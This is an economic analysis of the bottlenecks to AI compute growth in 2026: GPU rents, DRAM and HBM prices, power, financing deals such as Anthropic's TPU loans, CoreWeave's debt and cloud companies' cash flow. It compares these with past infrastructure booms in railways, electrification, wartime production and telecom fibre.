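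Advertised prices also differ from the prices customers pay. In mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised rates was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). S&P Global Energy now publishes daily GPU rental prices because differences in chip, provider and contract make them hard to compare. An executive at Neysa, an Indian cloud company, told Mint that customers renewing one-year H100 contracts face increases of 50 to 70% (*Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*). The sources agree that H100 rentals became more expensive during 2026, but they disagree on the size of the increase.

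### Why a four-year-old chip can gain value

New chips normally push down the rent of old ones like NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022. Suppose a new chip rents for $5 an hour and does 2.5 times as much work as an old one. The work an old chip does in an hour then costs $2 on the new chip, so nobody will pay more than $2 an hour for the old one. But if the new chips sell out, a customer who earns $6 from that work would pay up to $6 an hour for the old chip, because the alternative is not getting the work done.

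Ornn's September prices fit this pattern. A B200 rented for 2.1 times as much as an H100, but chips of its generation do up to 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic, so the older H100 was probably more expensive per unit of work.

The investor Tunguz concluded the opposite in spring 2026. The gap between B200 and H200 rents had widened from $0.28 an hour in November to $1.80, and he took this as a sign that older chips were losing value. But when both rents more than double, the gap between them grows even if the older chip keeps its value relative to the newer one. Since January, the H200's rent has risen by a larger percentage than the B200's.

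Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) offers a reason for the shortage. It calculates how many tokens the world's 3.4 million newest NVIDIA GPUs, which make up about 40% of all AI computing power, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open Chinese model.

A model first processes the whole prompt, and the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can do this. It then generates its answer one token at a time, and the limit is how fast the chip can read its memory. Epoch AI estimated how long each stage takes and adjusted the estimates to match 111 measured runs, in which chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

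| Length of prompt | Output the GPUs could produce |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

This capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and other providers process has grown about tenfold a year. If both trends continue, the ratio of demand to supply will grow about 2.9-fold each year.

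The date when demand overtakes supply is much less certain. By one estimate, the world uses about 5 billion tokens a second, including prompts. If eight in nine of those tokens are in prompts, users receive about 0.6 billion output tokens a second. The GPUs could produce 36 times that with short prompts. In that case, the surplus would last until early 2029.

Programming agents, though, use long prompts. Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily spent as much on it as some Apple engineers are allowed to, up to $300 a day, they would need 4 billion tokens a second. That is eight times what the GPUs could produce with the longest prompts, so GPUs may already be scarce for this kind of work.

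Memory speed matters most for long prompts, and rents seem to reflect this. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and in September it cost 39% more to rent.

### If the demand comes from programmers

The technology analyst Evans argues in *Ways to think about token pricing* that the shortage is temporary. He says the shortage in the first half of 2026 came from sudden success in "really just one use case, software development", which is quite a small field. More than a trillion dollars of data-centre spending is coming, models are becoming cheaper to run, and nobody knows how much of the new use pays for itself.

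Epoch AI's figures give a rough estimate of how long programmers alone could keep demand growing. Meta's staff each used about 1 million output tokens a day, and Apple's limit works out at about 25 million on a model priced like Kimi K2.6. If use grew tenfold a year, every engineer would go from Meta's level to Apple's limit in about 17 months. After that, growth would have to come from more programmers, agents that work without supervision, or other uses.

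Other uses were already growing. SemiAnalysis names image and video generation as a major source of demand in early 2026. Google's token count, which has grown about tenfold, includes the summaries in its search results. Evans says that today's infrastructure couldn't support a consumer product with hundreds of millions of daily users "at any price". Demand that depends on one use could collapse, but it could also grow enormously if a second use succeeds.

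GPU customers and investors are acting on different expectations. Some customers have renewed H100 contracts for four years, which makes sense only if they expect compute to stay scarce. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out GPUs, fell sharply in October as investors questioned whether such companies could earn enough to justify their debts.

### Memory

Conventional DRAM, the ordinary memory in servers, PCs and phones, has had the clearest price rise of any AI input. Most of the contract price data comes from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm.

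| Quarter | Change in conventional DRAM contract prices |
|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% |
| Q2 2026 | about +80% (TrendForce had forecast 58–63%) |
| Q3 2026 | about +40% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | +10–15% |

Evertiq (2026) reported the first figure, and DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) the second. The figures for the second and third quarters are second-hand, from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). The first four rows compound to a sevenfold rise in a year, which is probably too high. The contract price of a common DDR5 chip rose 5.5-fold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

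TechRadar also reports Counterpoint's estimate that DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter, while shipments rose only about 4%. If both figures cover the same year, the average price rose 4.5-fold and the supply elasticity was about 0.01. The three big memory makers made record profits, so higher costs can't explain most of the price increase.

Contract prices for HBM, the memory AI chips depend on most, at first fell in 2026 while conventional DRAM prices were doubling, because makers had agreed HBM prices in advance. The fall therefore didn't mean that HBM was becoming plentiful.

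The delay can't last, because both kinds of memory need the same factories. The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) reports that a server DRAM module overtook HBM in revenue per wafer in the first quarter. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, so it would have to sell for about $5.70 per gigabit to match the revenue per wafer of average DRAM at $1.90. IT之家's *TrendForce 预测：NAND 价格 2027Q2 有望下跌，通用 DRAM 价格仍维持上行* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects the price of HBM4, the newest type, to rise from $2.05 in 2026 to between $3 and $5.50 in 2027.

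박 (2026), in *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*, reports that chip designers are considering stacks of eight high-bandwidth memory (HBM) dies instead of the current twelve. The same number of dies would then fill 50% more stacks, although each gigabit would cost 10 to 20% more. This suggests that HBM is scarce, since companies rarely give up performance to save an input they can easily get.

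Contracts also distort the latest DRAM price figures. 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* reports that nearly half of the DRAM bought in the fourth quarter falls under long-term agreements with price caps. Part of the slowdown in price growth to 10 to 15% therefore comes from the caps rather than from easier supply.

### Margins, wafers and power

High profits can come from a shortage or from a lack of competition. NVIDIA reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, above 70% in almost every quarter from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. During that time GPUs went from very scarce to fairly easy to rent and, by the end, back towards scarce. Because the margin hardly changed, it mostly reflects NVIDIA's market power.

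TSMC seems to charge much less than its customers would pay. Evans puts its net income last year at $53 billion, less than half of Apple's. Rasgon estimates that wafers make up 2.5 to 3% of a data centre's capital cost, so doubling their price would add only $1.1 to $1.3 billion to a $44 billion site. Few buyers would cancel over that. The 2026 wafer shortage shows up more in how TSMC allocates wafers than in what it charges for them.

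PJM capped the price in its capacity auction after the auction's cost rose almost sevenfold in one year. Both of its 2025 auctions cleared at the cap, so their prices don't show how much scarcer capacity had become. The best evidence that gas turbines are scarce is that one buyer paid up to 46% extra for another customer's place in the queue. A site with power already connected saves its owner the wait for equipment and the cost of a private plant, about $5 billion per gigawatt of servers, so a buyer in a hurry should be willing to pay at least that much extra for one.

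### Which price rises matter

A large price rise may matter little to the buyer if the item is a small part of the total cost. The table therefore also shows roughly how much each rise adds to the cost of a gigawatt of servers, based on Epoch AI's figures of $44 billion to build it and $8.5 billion a year to own and run it.

| Item | Price change | Period | Added cost for 1 GW of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
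| H100 rent, one-year contract | +38% | October 2025 to March 2026 | not an input |
| H200 rent, hourly | +160% | January to October 2026 | not an input |
| HBM4 | +46–168% (forecast) | 2026 to 2027 | $0.7–2.7 billion, or 2–6% of building cost |
| Conventional DRAM | 5.5-fold | October 2025 to September 2026 | large, but no reliable figure |
| PJM capacity | 6.7-fold | one auction to the next | about $0.08 billion a year, or 1% of yearly cost |
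| Place in a turbine queue | +46% | reported in 2026 | at most $2.3 billion, or 5% of building cost |
| Power plant in place of a grid connection | about $5 billion | reported in 2026 | 11% of building cost |

The HBM row is based on about 340,000 Rubin GPUs per gigawatt, each with 288 gigabytes of HBM. The PJM row spreads the increase over roughly 150 GW of peak demand. The turbine row applies the 46% to a whole $5 billion power plant, which overstates the increase.

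PJM's capacity price rose more than the price of DRAM, but a data-centre owner would barely notice because capacity is a small part of a data centre's costs. If buyers cut their purchases of compute by 1% for every 1% rise in its total cost, reducing demand by 10% takes a 10% rise in that cost. An input that makes up 1% of the cost would have to become eleven times as expensive to cause this, while one that makes up half would need to rise by only 20%. So if a small input is the binding limit, its price should rise enormously, provided the seller is free to raise it.

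TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026. If memory prices average three times their 2025 level, the same memory would have cost 16% of the 2026 total at the old prices. The price rise alone would therefore make total capex about 45% higher than it would otherwise have been. Some of that memory goes into ordinary servers, so the effect on AI sites may be smaller.

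TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is harder to believe. It expects total capex to grow 50% and memory's share of it to reach 68%, so spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. That doesn't fit with the growth in data-centre openings that Goldman Sachs expects that year.

Expensive memory has already limited the supply of compute. SemiAnalysis says server makers raised AI server prices in early 2026 by far more than component costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters, which tightened the rental market.

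Judged by price alone, memory was the scarcest input in 2026, with power equipment well behind. But price can understate the scarcity of inputs that aren't sold to the highest bidder, such as places in the US grid queue and TSMC's wafers. Either could limit scaling as much as memory without a comparable price rise.

### What a fall in memory prices would mean

TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from early 2028, or from late 2027 in its pessimistic case, as 聯合新聞網's *需求能見度低、供應鏈轉趨保守 集邦估DRAM合約價明年Q4反轉向下* (2026) reports. Its reasons include new factory capacity, limits on electricity, tighter data-centre policy after the US midterm elections, and the possibility that NVIDIA will give less support to the companies that rent out its chips.

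Memory is useful only in a server that has a building, power and a buyer who can pay for it. If sites or money run short, cloud companies will order less memory and its price will fall, even though compute is as scarce as before. If memory becomes cheaper while GPU rents stay high, another input has probably become the limit. If both fall, supply has caught up with demand or demand has weakened.

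## Loan terms and cash flow: whether capital is the limit

Money buys all the other inputs. To raise it, a company has to persuade someone that its compute will earn back more than it costs, whereas a company short of gas turbines has to wait for a factory to make them. Lenders who are persuaded can change their minds within weeks, as telecom investors did in the early 2000s.

A company with extra money can outbid its rivals, but if they all raise more while supply barely grows, most of the extra money goes into higher prices, which then increase the amount everyone needs. Higher memory prices alone may have added about 45% to the big cloud companies' 2026 capex.

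Capital is the limit when a builder has a customer and could get the chips, site and power at today's prices, but can't raise the money to pay for them.

### How Anthropic borrowed nearly $50 billion

*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, August 2026) makes the best-documented case against a capital limit. In November 2025 Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was under $9 billion. Epoch AI has since traced almost $50 billion of debt behind the plan, with $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres.

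A special purpose vehicle, a company created for this one transaction, takes out the chip loan instead of Anthropic. It buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the loan. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt stays roughly in line with the equipment they could seize.

| Part of the chip loan | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
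|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Broadcom, which makes the TPUs with Google, earns more when Anthropic uses more of them. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The senior lenders get the proceeds first, and Broadcom covers any shortfall, up to a reported $29 billion. The junior lenders get whatever is left once the senior lenders are repaid.

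Broadcom's support explains only part of the 2.75-percentage-point gap between the A2 and B rates. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $32 billion. The senior lenders would recover all $30 billion they were owed without Broadcom's help, and the junior lenders would recover $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. Senior debt would therefore carry a lower rate even without a guarantee. If the racks sold for only $20 billion, the senior lenders would be $10 billion short, a loss that Broadcom's support covers.

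An unsupported senior loan would pay between 5.75% and 8.5%, so the support is worth at most 2.75 percentage points to the A2 lenders, or $660 million a year on their $24 billion. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* reports that the junior lenders paid only 98 to 99 cents for each dollar of debt. If the vehicle repays them in equal instalments over five years, their return is about 9%, which raises the upper bound on the support's value to a little over three points.

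That bound applies only to money that investors would have lent without Broadcom's support. They supplied $4.5 billion on the basis of Anthropic's promise and the racks. Nobody tested whether they would have supplied $34.5 billion on the same basis at any interest rate. If they wouldn't have, Broadcom's support was worth far more than the interest it saved.

Google plays a similar part in the data centres. Developers such as TeraWulf build them, and Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents them on Anthropic's behalf. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The $15.2 billion comes to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt of servers. That is three-quarters of Epoch AI's usual figure for everything except computing hardware, so the developers presumably have to find the rest. The debt for TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site carries 7.75% interest even with Google's support. Epoch AI thinks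 lenders are charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on what Google has promised.

### What lenders knew about Anthropic's revenue

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit for frontier labs. Part of its argument is that investors arranged much of the money in expectation of growth, before Anthropic's revenue took off.

The chip loan, which is $34.5 billion and almost 70% of the total, doesn't fit that description well. Apollo (2026), the investment firm that led it, announced the deal on 9 June, and Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May. Repaying the loan over five years at an average rate of 6% takes about $8.2 billion a year. That was nearly all of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025, but only about a sixth of it by May. Some investors may have agreed terms earlier, but Anthropic was a much stronger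 company when the deal closed than when it announced the plan.

The case therefore shows how closely the supply of capital follows revenue. It is weaker evidence that lenders will finance compute years before the revenue arrives.

### A second, harder loan

In August, Broadcom was seeking more than $60 billion of debt for chips for Anthropic and others (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*). The deal came through on 26 October at $63 billion. *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (Khaleej Times, 2026) puts the senior part at about $43.5 billion.

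Banks had become nervous by then. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek newspaper's account of the talks, Broadcom spent almost two months seeking commitments of more than $40 billion. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, eventually accepted higher interest rates and gave the banks more clarity about Broadcom's guarantees. ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, says he settled the deal with the banks' managers over the weekend before the announcement.

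Investors nevertheless took on much more of the risk. About $18 billion of the new debt has no Broadcom guarantee, four times as much as in June, and the unguaranteed share rose from 13% to roughly 30%. Blackstone is due to provide half of the unguaranteed debt and has to find other investors for the rest.

The banks may not be able to repeat this deal soon. They plan to sell about $22 billion of the debt as bonds, but only after the chips arrive in 2027. They have promised to cap the borrower's interest rate, so if market rates rise in the meantime, they will lose money on the sale. If they keep the loans, they can lend less for the next deal. Part of the debt from June has also been hard to sell.

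Supplier-backed lending is limited by the supplier's own credit. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to finance more than 20 GW through 2028. At $34.5 billion per gigawatt, 20 GW would take about $690 billion. If Broadcom supported the same share as in June, its guarantees could approach $600 billion, although they would shrink as the labs paid. The credit-rating agency Moody's has warned that doing several such deals in a short period would increase the risk to Broadcom.

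Anthropic also has to earn enough to pay for the chips it leases. Its filing for a stock market listing shows $125.2 billion of commitments to lease TPUs over five years, according to Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Reportedly Lines Up $60B AI Chip Financing As Anthropic Expands Compute*. Spread evenly, that is about $25 billion a year, more than half of its annualized revenue in May.

### The cloud companies run out of spare cash

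The largest cloud companies paid for most of the early buildout from their own earnings. In June, Epoch AI (2026) compared the operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their capex. Since 2023 their cash flow had grown about 23% a year and their capex about 70%. On those trends, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

Five Big Tech companies spent $230 billion in one quarter and took in $199 billion, according to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026). A year earlier they had $61 billion left over. Based on the companies' trends, Epoch AI had projected that capex would exceed operating cash flow at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both already had negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex). Alphabet's was −$9.07 billion, while analysts had expected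 −$36 million, according to UA.News' *Alphabet reports negative free cash flow of $9.07 billion* (2026). Of the five, only Microsoft still covered its spending.

One quarter can mislead, because Amazon collects a lot of its cash at the end of the year. The five could also borrow $31 billion a quarter for some time, since they remain profitable. The difficulty comes if both trends continue:

| Quarter | Capex | Operating cash flow | Money needed from elsewhere |
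|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2026 (actual) | $230 billion | $199 billion | $31 billion |
| Q3 2027 (on trend) | $391 billion | $245 billion | $146 billion |
| Q3 2028 (on trend) | $665 billion | $301 billion | $364 billion |

By late 2027 the companies would have to raise money at a rate of almost $600 billion a year, about twice the record $279 billion of bonds they had issued in 2026 by early December. They could use up savings or cut payments to shareholders first. After that, either lenders supply hundreds of billions more or capex growth falls from 70% a year towards 23%, the rate at which cash flow has grown. If capital became the limit, data centres would still open, but capex would grow more slowly.

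Analysts' forecasts are milder. *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (Khaleej Times, July 2026), a Reuters analysis, found that analysts expected $1.57 of extra capex for each extra dollar of cash flow between 2025 and 2027. But those forecasts have changed quickly, with the estimate of the five companies' 2026 capex rising from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

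### CoreWeave's interest bill

CoreWeave is much more exposed to lenders. In the third quarter of 2026, it reported $207 million of operating income and $846 million of interest expense, and lost $709 million (CoreWeave, 2026). Its debt is close to $47 billion.

CoreWeave's debt has grown in step with its business. Interest was four times operating income in the third quarter, down from six times a year earlier, and took 23% of revenue in both quarters. RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026) gives the company's forecast for fourth-quarter interest as $1.05 to $1.15 billion, which should be a similar share of revenue.

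New borrowing is the greater problem. Yields on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which give lenders no claim on particular chips, have risen to around 17.5%, while the company expects to pay only 7 to 7.5% on its next loan secured by NVIDIA chips. Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt site at $30 billion for hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Repaying those sums over five and fifteen years respectively would cost about $8.9 billion a year at 7.25% and $12.2 billion at 17.5%. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of rented chips earned $10–12 billion a year. After paying for electricity, the site would make a small profit at the lower rate and lose money at the higher one.

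CoreWeave has therefore ruled out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at these yields, Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports. It expects customers' prepayments and partners such as NVIDIA to fund most of its 2027 spending. Its chief executive says he could sell all of the company's capacity to waiting buyers today. Rents for its older chips rose 30 to 50% in a quarter. Demand is strong, and CoreWeave's access to money limits how fast it can add compute.

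### Who can still borrow

*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, partner content in The Information, bases its argument on the projected cost, nearly $7 trillion by 2030 if demand reaches 156 GW. Its three speakers are from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, companies that borrow and would benefit from cheaper loans, but they don't fully support the title. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said markets will always finance contracts with highly rated customers. Charles Fisher, Lambda's finance chief, said the mismatch between slow construction and fast demand "can be less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem".

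Lenders sounded more worried by autumn. Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026) reports on Bloomberg's interviews with more than 30 bankers, fund managers and private equity executives. All of them said that money for data centres had become much harder to get within a few months. The best-rated data-centre bonds yielded under 5% at the start of 2026 and now yield about 7%. The head of Ares, a large lender, is staying out of chip loans because he doesn't know how to judge how fast chips lose value. A hedge fund turned down one deal because the tenant could leave if the project ran more than three months late.

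This retreat has hit some borrowers far harder than others. Channel NewsAsia's *AI debt selloff exposes growing divide in financing its growth* reports a Reuters analysis of spreads, the extra yield investors demand over safe bonds:

| Borrower | Rise in spread over three months |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 0.15 points |
| Black Pearl Compute, with Amazon as its tenant | 0.61 points |
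| Data-centre projects, median | 1.18 points |
| Oracle | 1.78 points |
| Galaxy's Helios campus, with CoreWeave as its tenant | 2.90 points |
| CoreWeave, unsecured | 5.57 points |

Lenders care most about who will pay the rent, which fits Robbins's remark. In the same month that Anthropic got its $63 billion, Morgan Stanley struggled to sell a bond of about $300 million for a Lambda data centre in Kansas City, even at a much higher yield. Shares in IREN, another smaller builder, fell 42% within a month as its debt grew, according to Fakti.bg.

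By late 2026, capital was limiting many smaller builders, but probably not yet the best-connected labs or four of the five cloud companies. But the labs rely on some of those builders. Companies such as TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 are building Anthropic's data centres, and OpenAI rents from CoreWeave. Loans already signed will keep paying for chips and buildings in 2027, so a lending freeze would mostly reduce the compute that arrives after 2027.

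A shortage of another input can also lead to a shortage of capital. In late November, S&P Global Ratings downgraded the bonds of Edged Compute after delays in power transmission pushed the opening of its Chicago site into 2028. The downgrade will probably raise the company's borrowing costs.

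## What past infrastructure booms show

The British railway boom of the 1840s and the American fibre boom of the late 1990s both ended when investors pulled back. Earlier in each boom, money was easy to get and builders were short of something else. Early electrification and US war production also moved from one shortage to another.

| Boom | Scarce first | Scarce later | Time between them | What ended the boom |
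|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Acts of Parliament, and surveyors to prepare them | shareholders' cash | about 2 years | a credit crisis and poor returns |
| Electrification, from 1882 | a cheap way to carry power far | customers outside evening hours | 10–15 years | no single end; the Depression bankrupted indebted utilities |
| US war production, 1940–43 | machine tools | steel, copper and aluminium, then components | about a year each | the government cut its orders |
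| US telecom fibre, 1996–2002 | long-distance capacity | local connections and paying customers | 3–4 years | debts that revenue couldn't cover |

### Railways: from surveyors to cash

Each British railway needed its own Act of Parliament. Companies that wanted one in the 1846 session had to submit their plans by 30 November 1845, and surveyors' fees rose sharply as the date approached. Britain had about 2,000 miles of line open at the end of 1843, and Parliament authorised about 9,500 miles between 1844 and 1847.

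Investors in British railways had paid a deposit of a tenth or less of the price of their shares, and companies called in the rest as building went on. By 1847 railway construction took about 7% of national income and employed about a quarter of a million people. Britain was also paying for food imports after bad harvests. Credit seized up that October, and the government had to let the Bank of England exceed its legal limit on issuing notes. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the authorised mileage.

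New railway lines kept opening for a while, as AI sites with signed loans will in 2027. More miles opened in 1848 than in any other year of the boom, three years after share prices peaked.

### Electricity and the reverse salient

In 1882 Thomas Edison opened a power station on Pearl Street in New York. It supplied direct current at about 110 volts, which he could sell only within about a mile because of the cost of copper. For a given amount of power and a given percentage loss, the weight of copper in the wires is proportional to

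(distance ÷ voltage)²

If supplying customers one mile away takes 1 ton of copper, supplying them five miles away takes 25 tons. Edison's three-wire layout cut the copper by more than half, but this extended the reach by only about 60%. Alternating current saved far more copper because a transformer can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again at the customer's end. At 2,200 volts, the five-mile line needs only 1/400 as much copper, or about 125 pounds.

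Alternating current had no good motor until Nikola Tesla's designs of 1888. Niagara Falls began to power Buffalo, about 20 miles away, in 1896, fourteen years after Edison's Pearl Street power station opened. Finding enough demand then became the harder problem. In 1907 electricity reached only about 8% of US homes, and many generators stood idle outside the evening hours, so power companies sold cheap daytime electricity to streetcars and factories.

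In *Networks of power*, a study of electrification from 1880 to 1930, the historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a lagging part that holds back a whole system. In military usage, the term means a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind. O'Reilly's *Reverse Salient* gives the short reach of direct current as its example. Spinuzzi (2004) notes that Hughes preferred the term to "bottleneck". According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), reverse salients attracted so many inventors that several often found the same solution independently.

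Direct-current equipment kept some of its value after alternating current won. According to *What's Old Is New Again*, engineers found ways to connect the two systems, which limited the losses of cities that had already paid for direct current.

### Why one fix leads to the next problem

In *The Direction of Technological Change* (1969), the economist Nathan Rosenberg asked why inventors work on one problem and not another. He argued that mismatches between parts that depend on each other direct their attention. The desire to save money can't explain the choice, because a firm gains from any cut in costs.

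Improving one part of a machine tool made another part the limit. In 1900, Frederick Taylor and his colleagues exhibited a tool steel that cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, compared with 18 to 22 for older tools. Existing lathes couldn't take the strain or turn fast enough, so manufacturers gave them heavier beds, stronger drives and new gears. Milling machines became too strong for their cutters, and a redesigned cutter removed 50% more metal per horsepower.

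Interruptions can direct invention too. When a boilermakers' strike stopped part of William Fairbairn's works in Manchester in the 1830s, he responded by designing a riveting machine. With it, two men and a boy could fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had in a twelve-hour day. That is 16 times as many per worker per hour, far more than he needed to get through a strike. Rosenberg thought this was common, because the size of a discovery need not match the size of the problem that prompted it.

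The main difference between these ideas and a shadow price is that a shadow price takes today's designs as given. Copper had a positive shadow price for Edison, but the remedy was a system that needed hardly any of it. Hughes's term identifies the part that needs a better design, and Rosenberg argued that fixing that part will probably expose another weak one. Neither idea gives an amount or a date, while a shadow price gives an amount that holds only until someone changes the design.

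Rosenberg admitted that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. Histories of invention also mostly cover solved problems. The inputs AI companies report as scarce have shifted since 2023 in a way that resembles his sequence, but suppliers have eased those shortages at least as much by adding capacity as by inventing anything.

### War production: steel as a second budget

The first US war shortage was in machine tools, machines that cut and shape metal. TIME's *MANUFACTURING* reports that yearly deliveries rose from $200 million in 1939 to $840 million in 1941, and that planners then asked for $166 million a month in 1942. A U.S. Congress committee later recalled that output had grown to more than ten times the prewar average within three years.

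By the summer of 1942 materials were short. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the war administration, describes scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, that closed briefly because no metal arrived. By early 1943 valves, motors and other components were scarcer than metal for many programmes, so a shipyard with all the steel it needed could still be unable to finish its ships.

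Bidding couldn't determine who got the steel, because the government was paying for nearly all the weapons and had fixed most prices. The military's programmes for 1942 came to about $60 billion, while economists at the War Production Board, the civilian agency in charge, thought the country could produce about $40 billion. Actual production was about $44 billion. Generals resisted the economists' figures, partly because they wanted to invade Europe in 1943. The Hoover Institution's book review *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men* says General Marshall changed his mind late and very reluctantly.

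At first, officials rationed by giving each contract a priority rating. A supplier had to fill A-1 orders before A-2 orders. Officials and contractors gave up nothing by using the A-1 rating, so they put it on almost everything. The government then had to create higher ratings, which were soon overused too.

Suppose a mill can roll 100 tons of steel a month and three agencies each want 60 tons, all with the same A-1 priority rating. If the mill fills orders by date, the first agency gets 60 tons, the next gets 40 and the last gets nothing, however urgent its need. Inspectors found that some shipyards held steel they couldn't use for 18 months, while the navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines.

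The WPB's Controlled Materials Plan replaced ratings with quantities. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, describe how it worked:

1. Each agency, such as the Navy or the War Department, estimated how much steel, copper and aluminium it needed.
2. A WPB committee compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a share.
3. The agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed numbered allotments down to their subcontractors with each order.
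4. A mill filled the orders that carried a number. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

In the example, the agencies might get 40, 35 and 25 tons, and each would have to drop its own least useful project. The allotments worked as a second budget, in steel instead of dollars. Planners expected that controlling three metals would be enough, since an agency without steel for a tank wouldn't order an engine for it either. But suppliers still delivered components by rating and date, so the Navy could receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while the Army waited for equipment it needed urgently. In 1943 the WPB had to start scheduling components separately.

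Many historians credit the Controlled Materials Plan with the huge rise in arms output, but Landon-Lane and Rockoff think it came too late. When it became compulsory in July 1943, munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak. They also found that agencies and contractors left some of their allotments unused, so the shadow price of those allotments was close to zero. In the last quarter of 1943, agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel and got about 85% of it. But the main contractors were allotted only 96% of the expected supply of copper and 88% of the expected supply of aluminium.

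One explanation for the rise in wartime aluminium output is that it depended on profit and on how long factories took to build. Alcoa, the main producer, tripled its output between 1941 and 1943 once government contracts offered it good profits at little risk. Prices and profits therefore helped increase supply even when they didn't determine who received the metal.

Their tests can't rule out a modest effect from the plan, and they don't measure the effect of the earlier programme cuts. The Army cut its 1942 supply programme from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November. Those cuts may have done more than the allotments to end the scramble for metal, because they removed orders that nobody could fill.

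Rationing by price works when limited budgets force buyers to choose, and rationing by queue works when a place is costly to claim or somebody checks the claims. US grid queues have the same problem of inflated claims that wartime rationing had. The war boom ended because the government needed fewer weapons. Output levelled off in late 1943, and officials began to cancel orders.

### Fibre: capacity without customers

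When the United States opened its telecom markets to more competition in 1996, some long-distance routes were running short of capacity. New companies raised money easily and laid cable across the country. In 2000 fibre itself was scarce, and manufacturers sold all they could make.

Engineers had meanwhile found a way to send many colours of light through one fibre, each carrying its own data. In 1996 a system with 16 colours at 2.5 billion bits a second each could carry 40 billion bits a second. By about 2000 manufacturers offered systems with 160 colours at 10 billion bits a second each, which could carry 40 times as much. This is a clear case of Rosenberg's overshooting, because the new equipment relieved the shortage so thoroughly that most of the new cable had no use.

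Companies had also misjudged demand. Executives often repeated a claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, which would mean about 25,000-fold growth in four years. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, who worked at AT&T, found in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year, or 16-fold in four years. Most homes still reached the internet over slow telephone lines, which limited use of the long-distance network. Less than 5% of the fibre was carrying traffic when the boom collapsed. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom, which had also falsified its accounts, in July.

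### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In all four of these well-known booms, the shortage that first worried builders had eased before the boom ended, though four cases can't establish a rule. AI differs from them in at least two relevant ways.

Trains still run on lines from the 1840s, and companies that bought unused fibre cheaply after 2002 could connect newer equipment to it years later. AI chips lose value much faster. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a chip left idle for five years would compete with chips that do more than five times as much work per watt. Only the buildings, power equipment and similar assets, which make up about a third of a site's cost, could serve a later owner for decades.

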